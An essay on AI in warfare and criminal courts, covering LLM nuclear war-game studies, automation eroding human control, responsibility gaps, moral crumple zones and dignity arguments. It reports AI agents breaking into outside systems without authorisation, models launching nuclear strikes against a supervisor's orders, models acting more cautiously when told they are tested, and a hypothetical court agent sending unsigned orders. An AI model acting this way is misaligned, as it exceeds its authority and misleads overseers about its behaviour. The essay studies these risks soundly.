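Leaders who keep the final decision may still rely on software to assess a crisis and suggest options. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave in such a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action and told only that model that this was an accident.

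At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule escalated its already extreme choices.

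Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). In their simulated border crisis, the models avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that escalation may come from the goals of a game rather than from the models. But League and Dawson could not isolate the cause, because they ran each of the three versions of the crisis only a few times and had the models write their own moves rather than choose from a list. Even if goals are the cause, the finding is hardly reassuring, because an army would normally give its software an objective.

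Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across models. When the researchers gave a model the same escalation prompt five times, with the options in random order, it gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of prompts. A leader who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese rather than English.

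Models may also be more cautious in a test than in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 models without that sentence, but of only eight with it. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, but an army that tells a model it is being tested for caution could overestimate how cautious the model will be in a crisis.

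None of these simulations can estimate the probability of a real war. The models faced no real consequences, the researchers wrote the scenarios, and there is no record of leaders fighting a nuclear war to compare the results with. The experiments also do not show whether a real leader would follow a model's advice. They show even less about close-in guns or loitering munitions, which do not need a language model.

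### Control that fades

People can gradually lose control of a system even though the rules still give it to them. If the system works well, they practise the task less and managers assign fewer people to it, so the remaining staff have less time for each case. Disagreeing with the system takes more effort than agreeing and may require a justification. When the system fails, the person with the authority to stop it may no longer be able to. This is most dangerous where others still rely on that person as the last safeguard.

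The crash of Air France Flight 447 on 1 June 2009 shows how hard it can be to take over from automation. The aircraft's speed sensors froze over the Atlantic, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots. The plane was flying normally, and the pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings. They then made a series of errors that stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre attributes this partly to poor displays and to automated processes that the pilots did not understand. The Patriot officers who lost some of their tracking skills over 12 years are a more direct example of declining ability.

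Even a skilled person can be useless when time is short. Scharre gives the example of chess, where for a time people working with computers played better than either did alone. But when players had only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, the human added nothing and might even make the result worse. He expected that people would need more time per move to contribute as computers improved, until they could not help however long they had.

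C-RAM, an American system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, divides the work between software and a human operator in a way that Scharre considers close to ideal. The software tracks incoming shells and blocks fire around friendly aircraft, while the operator verifies each target and presses a button to authorise the shot. But if the software has been right for months, an operator who still checks each target will have the same record of approvals as one who only presses the button.

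The strongest objection is that losing a skill does no harm if the machine performs the task better and people never have to take the task back. There is also little evidence from bail and sentencing that people stop disagreeing with the machine. Judges often override risk scores, and in Virginia they used the scores less over time. A gradual loss of control is more plausible when machines draft rulings, because a draft is harder to reject than a number.

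### One tool in every courtroom

Courts can also repeat one error many times. Two judges may make different errors, such as being too harsh on defendants from another state or too lenient with those who have a job. But if both rely heavily on a tool that gives too much weight to pending charges, both will make the same error. Suppose judges in a state decide 10,000 cases involving pending charges a year, and the error changes the result from release to jail in 1 per cent of them. It would then send 100 people to jail each year. This harm would be less sudden than a wave of mistaken strikes, so it could continue unnoticed for years.

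The tool's decisions can then distort the data that developers use to improve it. For example, 20 per cent of released defendants might reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, while police detect half of these offences in one and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates would be 10 per cent and 5 per cent, and a tool trained on them would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky as people from the second. If judges responded by ordering closer supervision in the first neighbourhood, and officials then detected three quarters of the offences there, the recorded rate would rise to 15 per cent. The next version of the tool would rate these people as three times as risky, although their behaviour had not changed.

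The selective labels problem can also hide the error. If judges jail everyone with a high score, there are no outcomes to show that the score was too high.

The loop occurs only if developers update the tool with data that its own recommendations have influenced and don't correct for that influence. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points with fixed weights, so one judge's decision does not immediately affect the next score. Missed court dates also depend less on policing than new arrests do. And a shared error is easier to find than many individual ones, because researchers can test one formula more easily than the habits of 100 judges.

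Language models could create a different loop. If a model misstates a statute in draft rulings and judges publish them, later models may be trained on those rulings and lawyers may cite them. The mistake could then come to look like settled law. An appeal court can correct it, but only if someone appeals and the appeal judges do not rely on the same model.

### Systems that exceed their authority

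A system can also work well and still do something nobody authorised. This may happen when people give it a goal and broad access but state the limits only in its instructions. The system then uses its access to cross those limits in pursuit of the goal, and nobody is monitoring it closely enough to intervene. Such a system may have identified everything correctly, unlike a weapon that mistakes a jet for a missile.

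In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. Military simulations also provide some evidence of loss of control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Payne's models often misled each other, but this is not evidence of disobedience, because his rules allowed signals and actions to differ.

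The same failure could occur in a court if software permitted only to draft release orders were also able to send them to the jail. If its goal is to clear a backlog, it might send an order before the judge has signed it. The court could prevent this by making the software unable to send orders, which would be more reliable than instructing it not to.

Limiting a system's access is also the best reply to broader fears about such systems. A mine or a close-in gun cannot break into a computer to achieve its aim, and many tools need far less access than a general agent has. The danger grows when an institution connects a capable agent to many systems for convenience. Some apparent disobedience also results from a vague order, in which case the person who gave the order has to define its limits better.

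### When human control is the danger

In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* (2015) and other work, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that human soldiers are themselves a danger to civilians. Fear can make a soldier shoot too early, and anger can lead to revenge. A robot has neither emotion, and because it does not need to protect itself, it could hold fire until a suspect proved to be an attacker. Arkin's argument depends on future machines that can distinguish civilians from fighters at least as well as soldiers do. He does not claim that existing weapons can do all this.

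Scharre accepts that people make deadly mistakes and commit atrocities. But a machine, though it feels no anger, feels no reluctance either and cannot refuse an order that makes no sense. In Serbia on 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a bomb towards a reported radar site. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Because a human was still in control, he could act on something that neither the planners nor the bomb's guidance had allowed for.

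Judges can also be dangerous, though less dramatically, because the result of a case may depend on who hears it, as it did in Harris County. A simple tool would give the same result for the same record. This consistency helps if the record contains what matters, but not if the defendant's situation is unusual.

An example with invented figures illustrates how Arkin's and Scharre's views differ. Suppose an army carries out 300 attacks a day for 100 days. With human crews, 2 per cent of attacks are wrongful, which is six a day and 600 in total. With autonomous weapons, only 1 per cent are wrongful, except on one day when a shared fault makes half of them wrongful. That is 297 wrongful attacks over the other 99 days and 150 on the bad day, or 447 in total.

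These figures support both Arkin's claim that machines would spare more people overall and Scharre's claim that they would produce by far the worst day. If each wrongful attack did the same harm, the army should prefer the machines. But 150 wrongful attacks in one day could bring another state into the war, which might kill more people than the machines had saved. Arkin's case is therefore stronger for a few weapons with little ammunition, used against missiles or other targets their sensors can identify well. Scharre's is stronger for large numbers of weapons, unfamiliar conditions and crises in which a mistake could start a war.

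Courts have more reason to care about the average error rate. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than judges overall but repeats the same error across cases, judges can rehear those cases and release people once someone discovers the error. If that takes a month, those people will have spent up to a month in jail. Correcting the error this way works only if someone looks for it and judges can still decide the cases without the tool.

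## Who answers for the harm

A family that has lost a son to a mistaken strike, or a man who has spent a month in jail because of a faulty risk score, may want punishment, compensation, an explanation, or an assurance that it won't happen again. The law handles these wishes separately. Criminal law punishes guilty people, and the doctrine of command responsibility extends guilt to superiors who let subordinates commit crimes. State responsibility obliges a country to make reparation for its breaches of international law, while civil liability lets an injured person claim damages. Officials may owe an explanation even if nobody did anything wrong. Arguments about who is responsible for a machine often go wrong because they treat these different kinds of responsibility as one.

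### Machines that learn in use

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely and having alternatives. Ordinary machines fit this principle because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to do that.

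Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. No one would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. In his second example, the vehicle steers itself and remembers which kinds of ground were easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the technician gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are part of how they work. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

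The argument moves rather quickly from "nobody could predict this mistake" to "nobody is responsible for it". Somebody chose to use a machine that was bound to make mistakes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. This traces the harm back to an earlier decision that people did control, but it does not help assign responsibility if everyone took proper care with that decision too.

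### Sparrow's case against killer robots

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) turned the gap into an argument against a class of weapons in his article *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It has not malfunctioned or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs as follows:

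1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot justly bear it.
3. Nor can the commander who sent the weapon.
4. Nor can the machine.
5. So the army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow's main reason for the first premise is respect. If nobody takes responsibility for killing enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. The rules of war must also apply to someone. He accepts that some accidents are no one's fault, so the premise excludes only weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

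If the programmers warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. If the system learns, it may also make choices the programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow thinks this is fair if the weapon is merely unpredictable, but not if it really chooses its own targets. Finally, a machine can be responsible only if people can punish it. This means it must be able to suffer in a way that would make people feel remorse if they found out it was innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

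A machine could be too independent for its commander to be held responsible for what it does, yet not independent enough to be held responsible itself. Sparrow compares such a machine to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but doesn't fully understand their moral weight.

Sparrow did not apply the argument to the weapons of his day, which he compared to other long-range weapons that can go astray. He had in mind machines that form and revise something like beliefs and values, so the argument would not cover a loitering munition that attacks whatever matches a profile people wrote.

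### Does every death need a culprit?

The premise about the commander looks weak. If she sends out a weapon without knowing roughly what it will attack, she has already done something wrong. If she has good evidence that it will work as intended, a rare mistake resembles the stray shell. Sparrow would answer that neither description fits a weapon that chooses, but whether it is fair to blame her depends on what she knew and could have done, not on whether the process inside the machine counts as a choice. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is to blame for the bites, even though the dog chose whom to bite.

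*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the same journal as Sparrow's, argues that his reasoning is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One difficulty is that Sparrow relies on a middle category of machines that make their own decisions but can't be held responsible for them. If a machine does decide for itself, it is odd to excuse it completely, and if it doesn't, the people who built and deployed it can still be held responsible. The child soldier shows that the category exists, but is an awkward example for Sparrow because most people would hold the adult who armed the child responsible.

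Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dispute the first premise instead. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) reports that they compare autonomous weapons to bridges. A bridge may collapse even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for a weapon if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

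Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people dispute what it means for artificial intelligence. This reply is more convincing for a new learning system than for a ship's gun that has been in service for decades. Bridges also differ from weapons in that the people at risk from a collapse benefit from using the bridge, while a civilian beneath a loitering munition gets no benefit from it.

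Sparrow's own reasons suggest that relatives who want to know who decided and why need someone who answers to them, but that person need not be guilty. Baum and colleagues defend a similar idea for AI agents, which they call "strict moral answerability". Whoever sets an agent's rules owes an explanation for what it does, even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. A commander who launches a weapon is in much the same position. The first premise is therefore convincing if "responsible" means answerable, but much less so if it means guilty.

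### Why a mistaken strike is seldom a war crime

Suppose a munition that searches a town for military trucks destroys a bus full of civilians. If the commander intended this, she committed a war crime. If she launched the weapon knowing that it couldn't tell buses from trucks, she was reckless, meaning that she knowingly accepted the risk. International courts have convicted people of some war crimes for recklessness. But under the statute of the International Criminal Court, recklessness is generally not enough, and the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Ordinary carelessness meets neither standard, and a commander who had good test results and checked the area has committed no crime.

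When an army uses many weapons, its headquarters can expect a mistaken strike somewhere even though no commander has reason to expect one from her own launch. Suppose 1,000 commanders each launch one munition, and each munition has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle by mistake. On average, one munition will do so, and the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind behind a particular act, and in this case there may be none.

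Command responsibility doesn't fill the accountability gap. It applies if a superior had effective control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crime, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. But an autonomous weapon has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime for its commander to prevent, and its commander cannot punish it.

It is also unclear what would give a commander reason to know. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. One munition's mistake should probably count as such a warning for everyone who uses the same software. A commander who ignores that warning and launches another munition may be reckless herself, so it is easier to hold someone criminally responsible for the second mistake than for the first.

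States could also punish negligence, and some already do. American military law punishes killing through culpable negligence. An international crime of negligence would be riskier. Fatal accidents are common in war, so the crime could cover a huge number of officers, and prosecutors might pick among them for political reasons. The crime also would not cover a commander who took every reasonable precaution.

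### Making states pay

When a country's armed forces use a weapon, the strike counts as that country's act. If it violates international humanitarian law, the country owes full reparation, even if no individual had a guilty mind. Reparation can take years to obtain. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting fault.

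Victims of a lawful attack have no such claim. The rule of proportionality allows some civilian deaths, and an honest, reasonable mistake about a target may not be a violation at all. Victims can seldom sue for damages instead. The roboticist and philosopher Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute that "you don't really have liability in war". The US military could sue the supplier of a faulty weapon, but a person wrongly hit is in a much worse position to sue.

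Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, wants to close this gap with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the injurer pays damages. She first proposed the scheme for autonomous weapons. Under strict liability, a state would pay for serious violations by these weapons even if nobody had been careless. Victims would not have to identify a careless person among the designers, testers and officers involved. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extends the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks.

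Strict liability also affects how many weapons a state uses. If states paid only for negligence, a careful army would owe nothing no matter how many munitions it launched. Under strict liability, an army that launches 2,000 of the munitions in the example rather than 1,000 should expect to pay for two mistaken strikes rather than one.

A rich state might treat war-tort payments as a running cost, and if awards depended on lost earnings, it would pay little for killing poor people. Claimants would need a tribunal whose authority states accept, and they would have to show whose weapon hit them, which is hard when both sides use similar drones. The money would also come from taxpayers. Human Rights Watch (2015) points out that punishing the guilty person gives victims some satisfaction and helps avoid collective blame. This is a reason to keep criminal trials alongside war torts, which Crootof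 does not intend as a replacement.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is really at least four. Their distinction is useful for testing a remedy such as war torts:

| Gap | What is missing | If the state pays for a mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | Remains open if nobody acted wrongly |
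| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to one another | Remains open if nobody understands why the weapon struck |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain themselves to a public body that can judge them | Remains open if a settlement ends the inquiry |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | May narrow if the cost changes what the army buys and how it trains |

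Other remedies leave different gaps. Software that displays its reasons would help an operator explain a strike, but a soldier who knows the law may still misuse the weapon because she was poorly trained or her superiors pressured her. Convicting her would settle who is to blame, but the manager who thought only about the product's benefits would still be unaware of his duties. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that better technology or new liability rules will be enough. They propose instead to design the whole system of people and machines for meaningful human control, though they only sketch how.

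They also reject Matthias's view that learning machines created the problem. Large organisations have long caused harm to which many people each contributed a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Patriot was not a learning machine, but responsibility for the loss of the Tornado over Kuwait was still hard to locate because the causes ranged from the Patriot's software to the crew's training and the aircraft's transponder.

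### The nearest human takes the blame

When responsibility is hard to locate, people may assign it to whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for applied ethnography. An Observer column reproduced on the blog Memex applies the term to the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of Air France Flight 447 and the safety driver in an Uber car.

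A rule that a human must approve every strike can create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Suppose an army adopts such a rule and gives a reviewer three proposed targets a minute. She sees a name, an address and a confidence score for each, but not the evidence behind them. When a strike kills the wrong family, the software company says that its product only made a recommendation, and the commander says that his unit followed the procedure. Everyone else involved can point to the reviewer's later decision, because the computer recorded her approval and the procedure required her to verify the target.

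She did give her approval, but she doesn't meet Matthias's conditions for responsibility. She didn't know the relevant facts and could not have learned them in 20 seconds. She could have refused to approve anything, which may make her partly responsible, but the army would probably have replaced her. The people who set the pace and designed the screen had more control over the error rate than she did. Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe can be responsible if the label is wrong.

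In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause in the Geneva negotiating text that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The clause does not determine which human has to answer. The group added that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful control, and the reviewer's case shows why. She also fails the tracing condition if she does not understand the system that proposes the targets.

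However, the idea of a crumple zone can be used to excuse too much. Members of the Vincennes crew had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing, but reported that it was descending. Poor displays and stress reduce their blame, but they had information that the reviewer lacks. A fair inquiry has to ask what the operator could see, how much time she had, and whether a competent person in her place would have caught the mistake.

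### When a secret score is wrong

Suppose a judge jails a defendant before trial partly because a commercial tool wrongly rated him high risk. Perhaps a clerk entered another man's conviction, or the formula, whose weights the company keeps secret, gives too much weight to pending charges.

The man harmed by the order cannot sue the judge who signed it. American judges have absolute immunity from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even careless or malicious ones, unless they clearly had no jurisdiction. This immunity is meant to let them decide cases without fear of the losing side. The judge can explain why she relied on the score, but she doesn't know why it was high.

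Whether a judge deserves moral blame depends on the mistake. It is fair to blame her if she signed a draft ruling without reading it. If the mistake was a faulty weight in a secret formula, it was not hers, because she could not have checked it. She might still be at fault for relying heavily on a formula that neither she nor the defence could examine.

The company may say that it sold only advice and that judges make the decisions. Product liability law may not help either. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a woman sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, saying that a man released under the tool had killed her son. A US federal appeals court rejected her claim because it held that the tool was not a "product" under New Jersey's product liability law. Trade secrecy is another obstacle. A defendant may need to see the formula to show that it is faulty, but the company may refuse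 to show it without proof that he needs it.

The agency that bought the tool had the most control before the harm occurred. It could have made disclosure a condition of the contract and tested the scores on local defendants. Wisconsin's courts were using COMPAS before anyone had done such testing. But public agencies often have legal immunities too, and the officials who chose the tool may have done so years earlier, without ever meeting a defendant.

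Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a public accountability gap that arises when discretion moves from officials who deal with citizens to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees and who often work for private companies. Several organisations may also exchange and alter the data, so a citizen can struggle to find out who introduced a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

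Elish's metaphor of the moral crumple zone needs to change for courts. The drone reviewer may lose her career or her freedom over a mistake she could not prevent. The judge takes formal responsibility for the order, but her immunity protects her from liability for it, and the defendant absorbs most of the damage.

### What an appeal can repair

An appeal works best against a wrong fact. If the report lists a conviction that belongs to someone else, the defendant can prove it, and a higher court can release him or order a new hearing. He doesn't need to know the formula or show that anyone did anything wrong.

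A wrong weight is much harder to correct, because checking the facts in the report does not reveal it. Even if the defendant discovers it, the appeal may fail because the judge gave other reasons for the decision, as Loomis's judge did. An appeal court that accepts those reasons need not decide whether the score was accurate. The tool can then remain in use, and the agency may learn nothing from the case.

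An appeal can also come too late, since a defendant held before trial may plead guilty or have his charges dropped before a higher court hears him. If he wins in time, he gets out, but winning does not in itself compensate him for a job he lost while in jail.

An appeal also helps only the person who brings it. If 100 people were jailed because of the same faulty weight in the formula and one of them wins, the other 99 stay in jail until someone identifies and reopens their cases. That may require information from both the company and the court, since the company may be the only one that knows the formula and the court may be the only one that knows who was jailed. If the tool instead rated a dangerous man as low risk, the prosecution may be able to challenge his release, but a person he later attacks cannot appeal because they were never a party to the case.

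## Whether some decisions belong to humans alone

Some philosophers and lawyers think no machine should decide who goes to prison or who dies, even if it made no mistakes, or far fewer than people make. On their view, a man jailed because of an accurate risk score could still object that a machine had decided his case. Their opponents reply that anyone who insists on a less accurate human is accepting extra deaths and wrongful detentions for reasons that are hard to specify.

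*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, an article on how to argue for a ban, explains why campaigners care about this question. It argues that the principle that humans should make life-and-death decisions is a stronger basis for a ban than the rule of distinction. Engineers might one day build a weapon that reliably tells soldiers from civilians, but a machine would still be making those decisions.

### The dignity argument

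Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asked the UN Human Rights Council to assume that autonomous weapons could obey the law and save lives on average. Might it still be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill"? If so, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify using them. The argument for answering yes runs roughly as follows:

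1. A decision to kill respects a person's dignity only if whoever makes it considers what that person's life is worth.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can do this.
3. A machine doesn't understand it. It compares sensor readings with a description.
4. So a machine that decides to kill a person treats that person as an object.
5. This is wrong even if the person is a lawful target and fewer people die overall.

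Heyns supported the third premise by saying that machines "lack morality and mortality". He later said that people become "zeros and ones" in the sights of autonomous weapons, a remark quoted in the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The paper adds that how an attacker decides to kill matters as well as the death itself. The argument would no longer apply to a future machine that understood what a life is worth, even though the machine still could not die. The first premise is more disputed, because many lawful killings in war don't seem to meet it.

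*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) reaches the same conclusion partly through the law. Under ICRC guidelines, a civilian loses protection for taking part in hostilities only if his act is likely to do enough harm, causes it directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. To apply these tests, a soldier has to interpret causes and intentions. Asaro separates whether a machine could do this acceptably from whether it should. On the second question, he argues that killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that nothing can guarantee this without human control.

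But Asaro's argument depends on what "arbitrary" means. If a strike is arbitrary when nothing about the victim justified it, a perfectly accurate machine would never kill arbitrarily. If a strike is arbitrary when no human considered it, the argument is circular. Asaro's case therefore depends on a simpler claim, that taking a life is so grave that each killing deserves a human's attention.

### Shells and mines

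One objection to the dignity argument is that it also applies to ordinary weapons. An artillery crew may shell a wood where 40 enemy soldiers are hiding without thinking about any one of them, so if dignity requires someone to consider each life separately, artillery violates it too. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity and that their opponents should not rely on this argument alone.

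Asaro can reply that the shell is only the means, and that a person decided to fire it at those soldiers. He asks for an informed human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force, and an artillery crew can make that decision without knowing who is in the wood.

Mines are harder to defend in this way. The ICRC points out that the people who lay them do not know who will set them off or when, which could be a primitive form of handing the decision to a machine. Supporters of the dignity argument can accept this and condemn mines too. Heyns claims that concern about giving machines power over life and death was among the reasons states banned landmines, but the ICRC's account gives this little support. The ICRC recalls appeals to "landmine carnage" and humanitarian consequences, and says that earlier debates about weapons focused on their effects. A state could have joined the mine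 ban without having a view on machines and dignity.

### What the people under attack would choose

Suppose the people of a town could choose whether human crews or autonomous weapons attack the enemy soldiers stationed there. Human crews would wrongly hit civilians in 20 of every 1,000 attacks, and autonomous weapons in 10. Most of the townspeople would presumably choose the autonomous weapons, and it seems strange to overrule them to protect their own dignity.

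Their choice shows that accuracy matters a great deal, but the more accurate method may still have other faults. Similarly, a judge who is biased toward acquitting people like the defendant is still biased, even if the defendant prefers him.

The enemy soldiers may also choose differently from the civilians. They are lawful targets, so a more accurate weapon is more likely to kill them. Heyns deliberately asked about attacks on anyone, including enemy fighters. According to the ICRC, a human who sees somebody matching the description of an enemy can still decide not to attack, for reasons beyond the law. A soldier might therefore prefer a human attacker, who could spare him. But human control does not ensure that anyone will consider his life. The attacker might hate him, and it is hard to see how being killed out of hatred respects his dignity.

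In another answer to the argument from accuracy, Asaro writes that if a system can tell civilians from combatants better than soldiers can, it could advise soldiers and leave the decision to them. This would work well if people rejected only bad advice, but most of the judges studied in one large American city made worse predictions in bail cases when they overrode the algorithm. If soldiers did the same, attacks might wrongly hit civilians 15 times in 1,000 when soldiers decide with the machine's advice, rather than 10 when the machine decides alone.

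An army could avoid much of this harm by requiring a human to choose each attack and letting the machine veto it. A human would then have considered every killing, and an attack would be wrongful only if both had made a mistake. However, the army would miss more targets and attack more slowly. Speed matters most in defence against missiles, where the dignity argument hardly applies because the target is not a person. Asaro himself was willing to discuss exempting such defences from a ban. The Tornado's crew died in 2003 because the Patriot system misclassified their aircraft as a missile, and that error is enough to explain what was wrong with their deaths, without the dignity argument.

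### Respect in the decision to deploy

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon can think hard about the people it may kill, so her decision to use it could show them the respect that the dignity argument demands. The ICRC replies that she approves only a general description of the targets, an area and a period of time, so she does not specifically intend each attack.

This answer is convincing for some weapons but weak for others. If she is watching a trench full of enemy soldiers and sends a munition to attack anyone in it during the next two minutes, she knows at least as much about them as the artillery crew knows about the soldiers in the wood, and probably more. But if she sends the same munition to search a province for enemy soldiers for a week, nobody has considered the people it finds. It is hard to object to the first attack on grounds of dignity without objecting to artillery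 as well. The dignity argument works better as a limit on how general a decision to kill may be than as a ban on every weapon that selects its own targets.

### A worse judge who is human

Many governments, including the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States, have endorsed some claim to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*. Asaro bases the claim on due process, which he describes as a right to question the rules, and whether they suit the case, before someone who can understand the point. He concludes that a machine would not be an acceptable replacement for a judge, however well it performed. He also wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from conflicting legal arguments. Language models have made that remark look dated, but his main argument does not depend on it.

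Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, takes the opposite view. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a competition in writing judicial opinions. He argues that people should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beats human judges in this competition and can be protected against hacking. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), he said it was hard to see why anyone should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

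In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written, are committed to welcoming machine judges. He imagines a new country in 2030 where elected humans write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can ask it for an opinion in advance, which would help someone who wants to know whether a plan is legal. But legislators often write words such as "reasonable" or "excessive" because they want someone else to make the moral judgement. Judge.AI would have to make that judgement, and being good at reading text does not show that it should.

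In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered whether anything justifies a general right to a human decision. He examined overall accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the machine's reasoning, and effects on society as a whole, and found none of them sufficient. He preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would take account of due process, privacy and equality.

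Huq and Asaro disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Huq is writing about decisions that officials make in large numbers, such as those on welfare and bail, where past data allow useful predictions. He thinks this excludes many matters that courts now settle at trial, and that machines should not make morally charged judgements. Under his argument, software could therefore predict whether a defendant will miss court, but not decide whether the defendant deserves prison.

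Volokh's competition depends on people being able to recognise good judging from the opinion itself. In a 2019 article, the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argued that machine adjudication could change what people take good judging to be. They contrasted equitable justice, which leaves room for discretion in the individual case, with codified justice, which favours standard rules and consistent results. Machines are better suited to codified justice. As courts use them more, lawyers and the public may come to value consistency more and discretion less, which would make the machines look better. A machine could then win Volokh's competition partly because the panel's idea of a good opinion had changed. This prediction is plausible but unproven. Defendants whose freedom now depends on which magistrate is sitting might also welcome the change.

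### Mercy and a hearing

One reason people may want a human judge is the possibility of mercy, a milder result than the law would normally impose. Huq replies that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. Nobody is, but a defendant can still have an interest in facing someone able to show it. Software would not be showing mercy if it reduced one sentence in 20 at random, which would be a lottery, or if it reduced sentences for listed reasons, which would be applying another rule. However, a human could grant mercy later, for example through a pardon, so a defendant could still hope for it even if software made the original decision.

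Heyns sees the reluctance of legal systems to try people in their absence as a sign that personal contact matters in grave decisions. A simpler explanation is that an absent defendant cannot be heard or answer the evidence against him.

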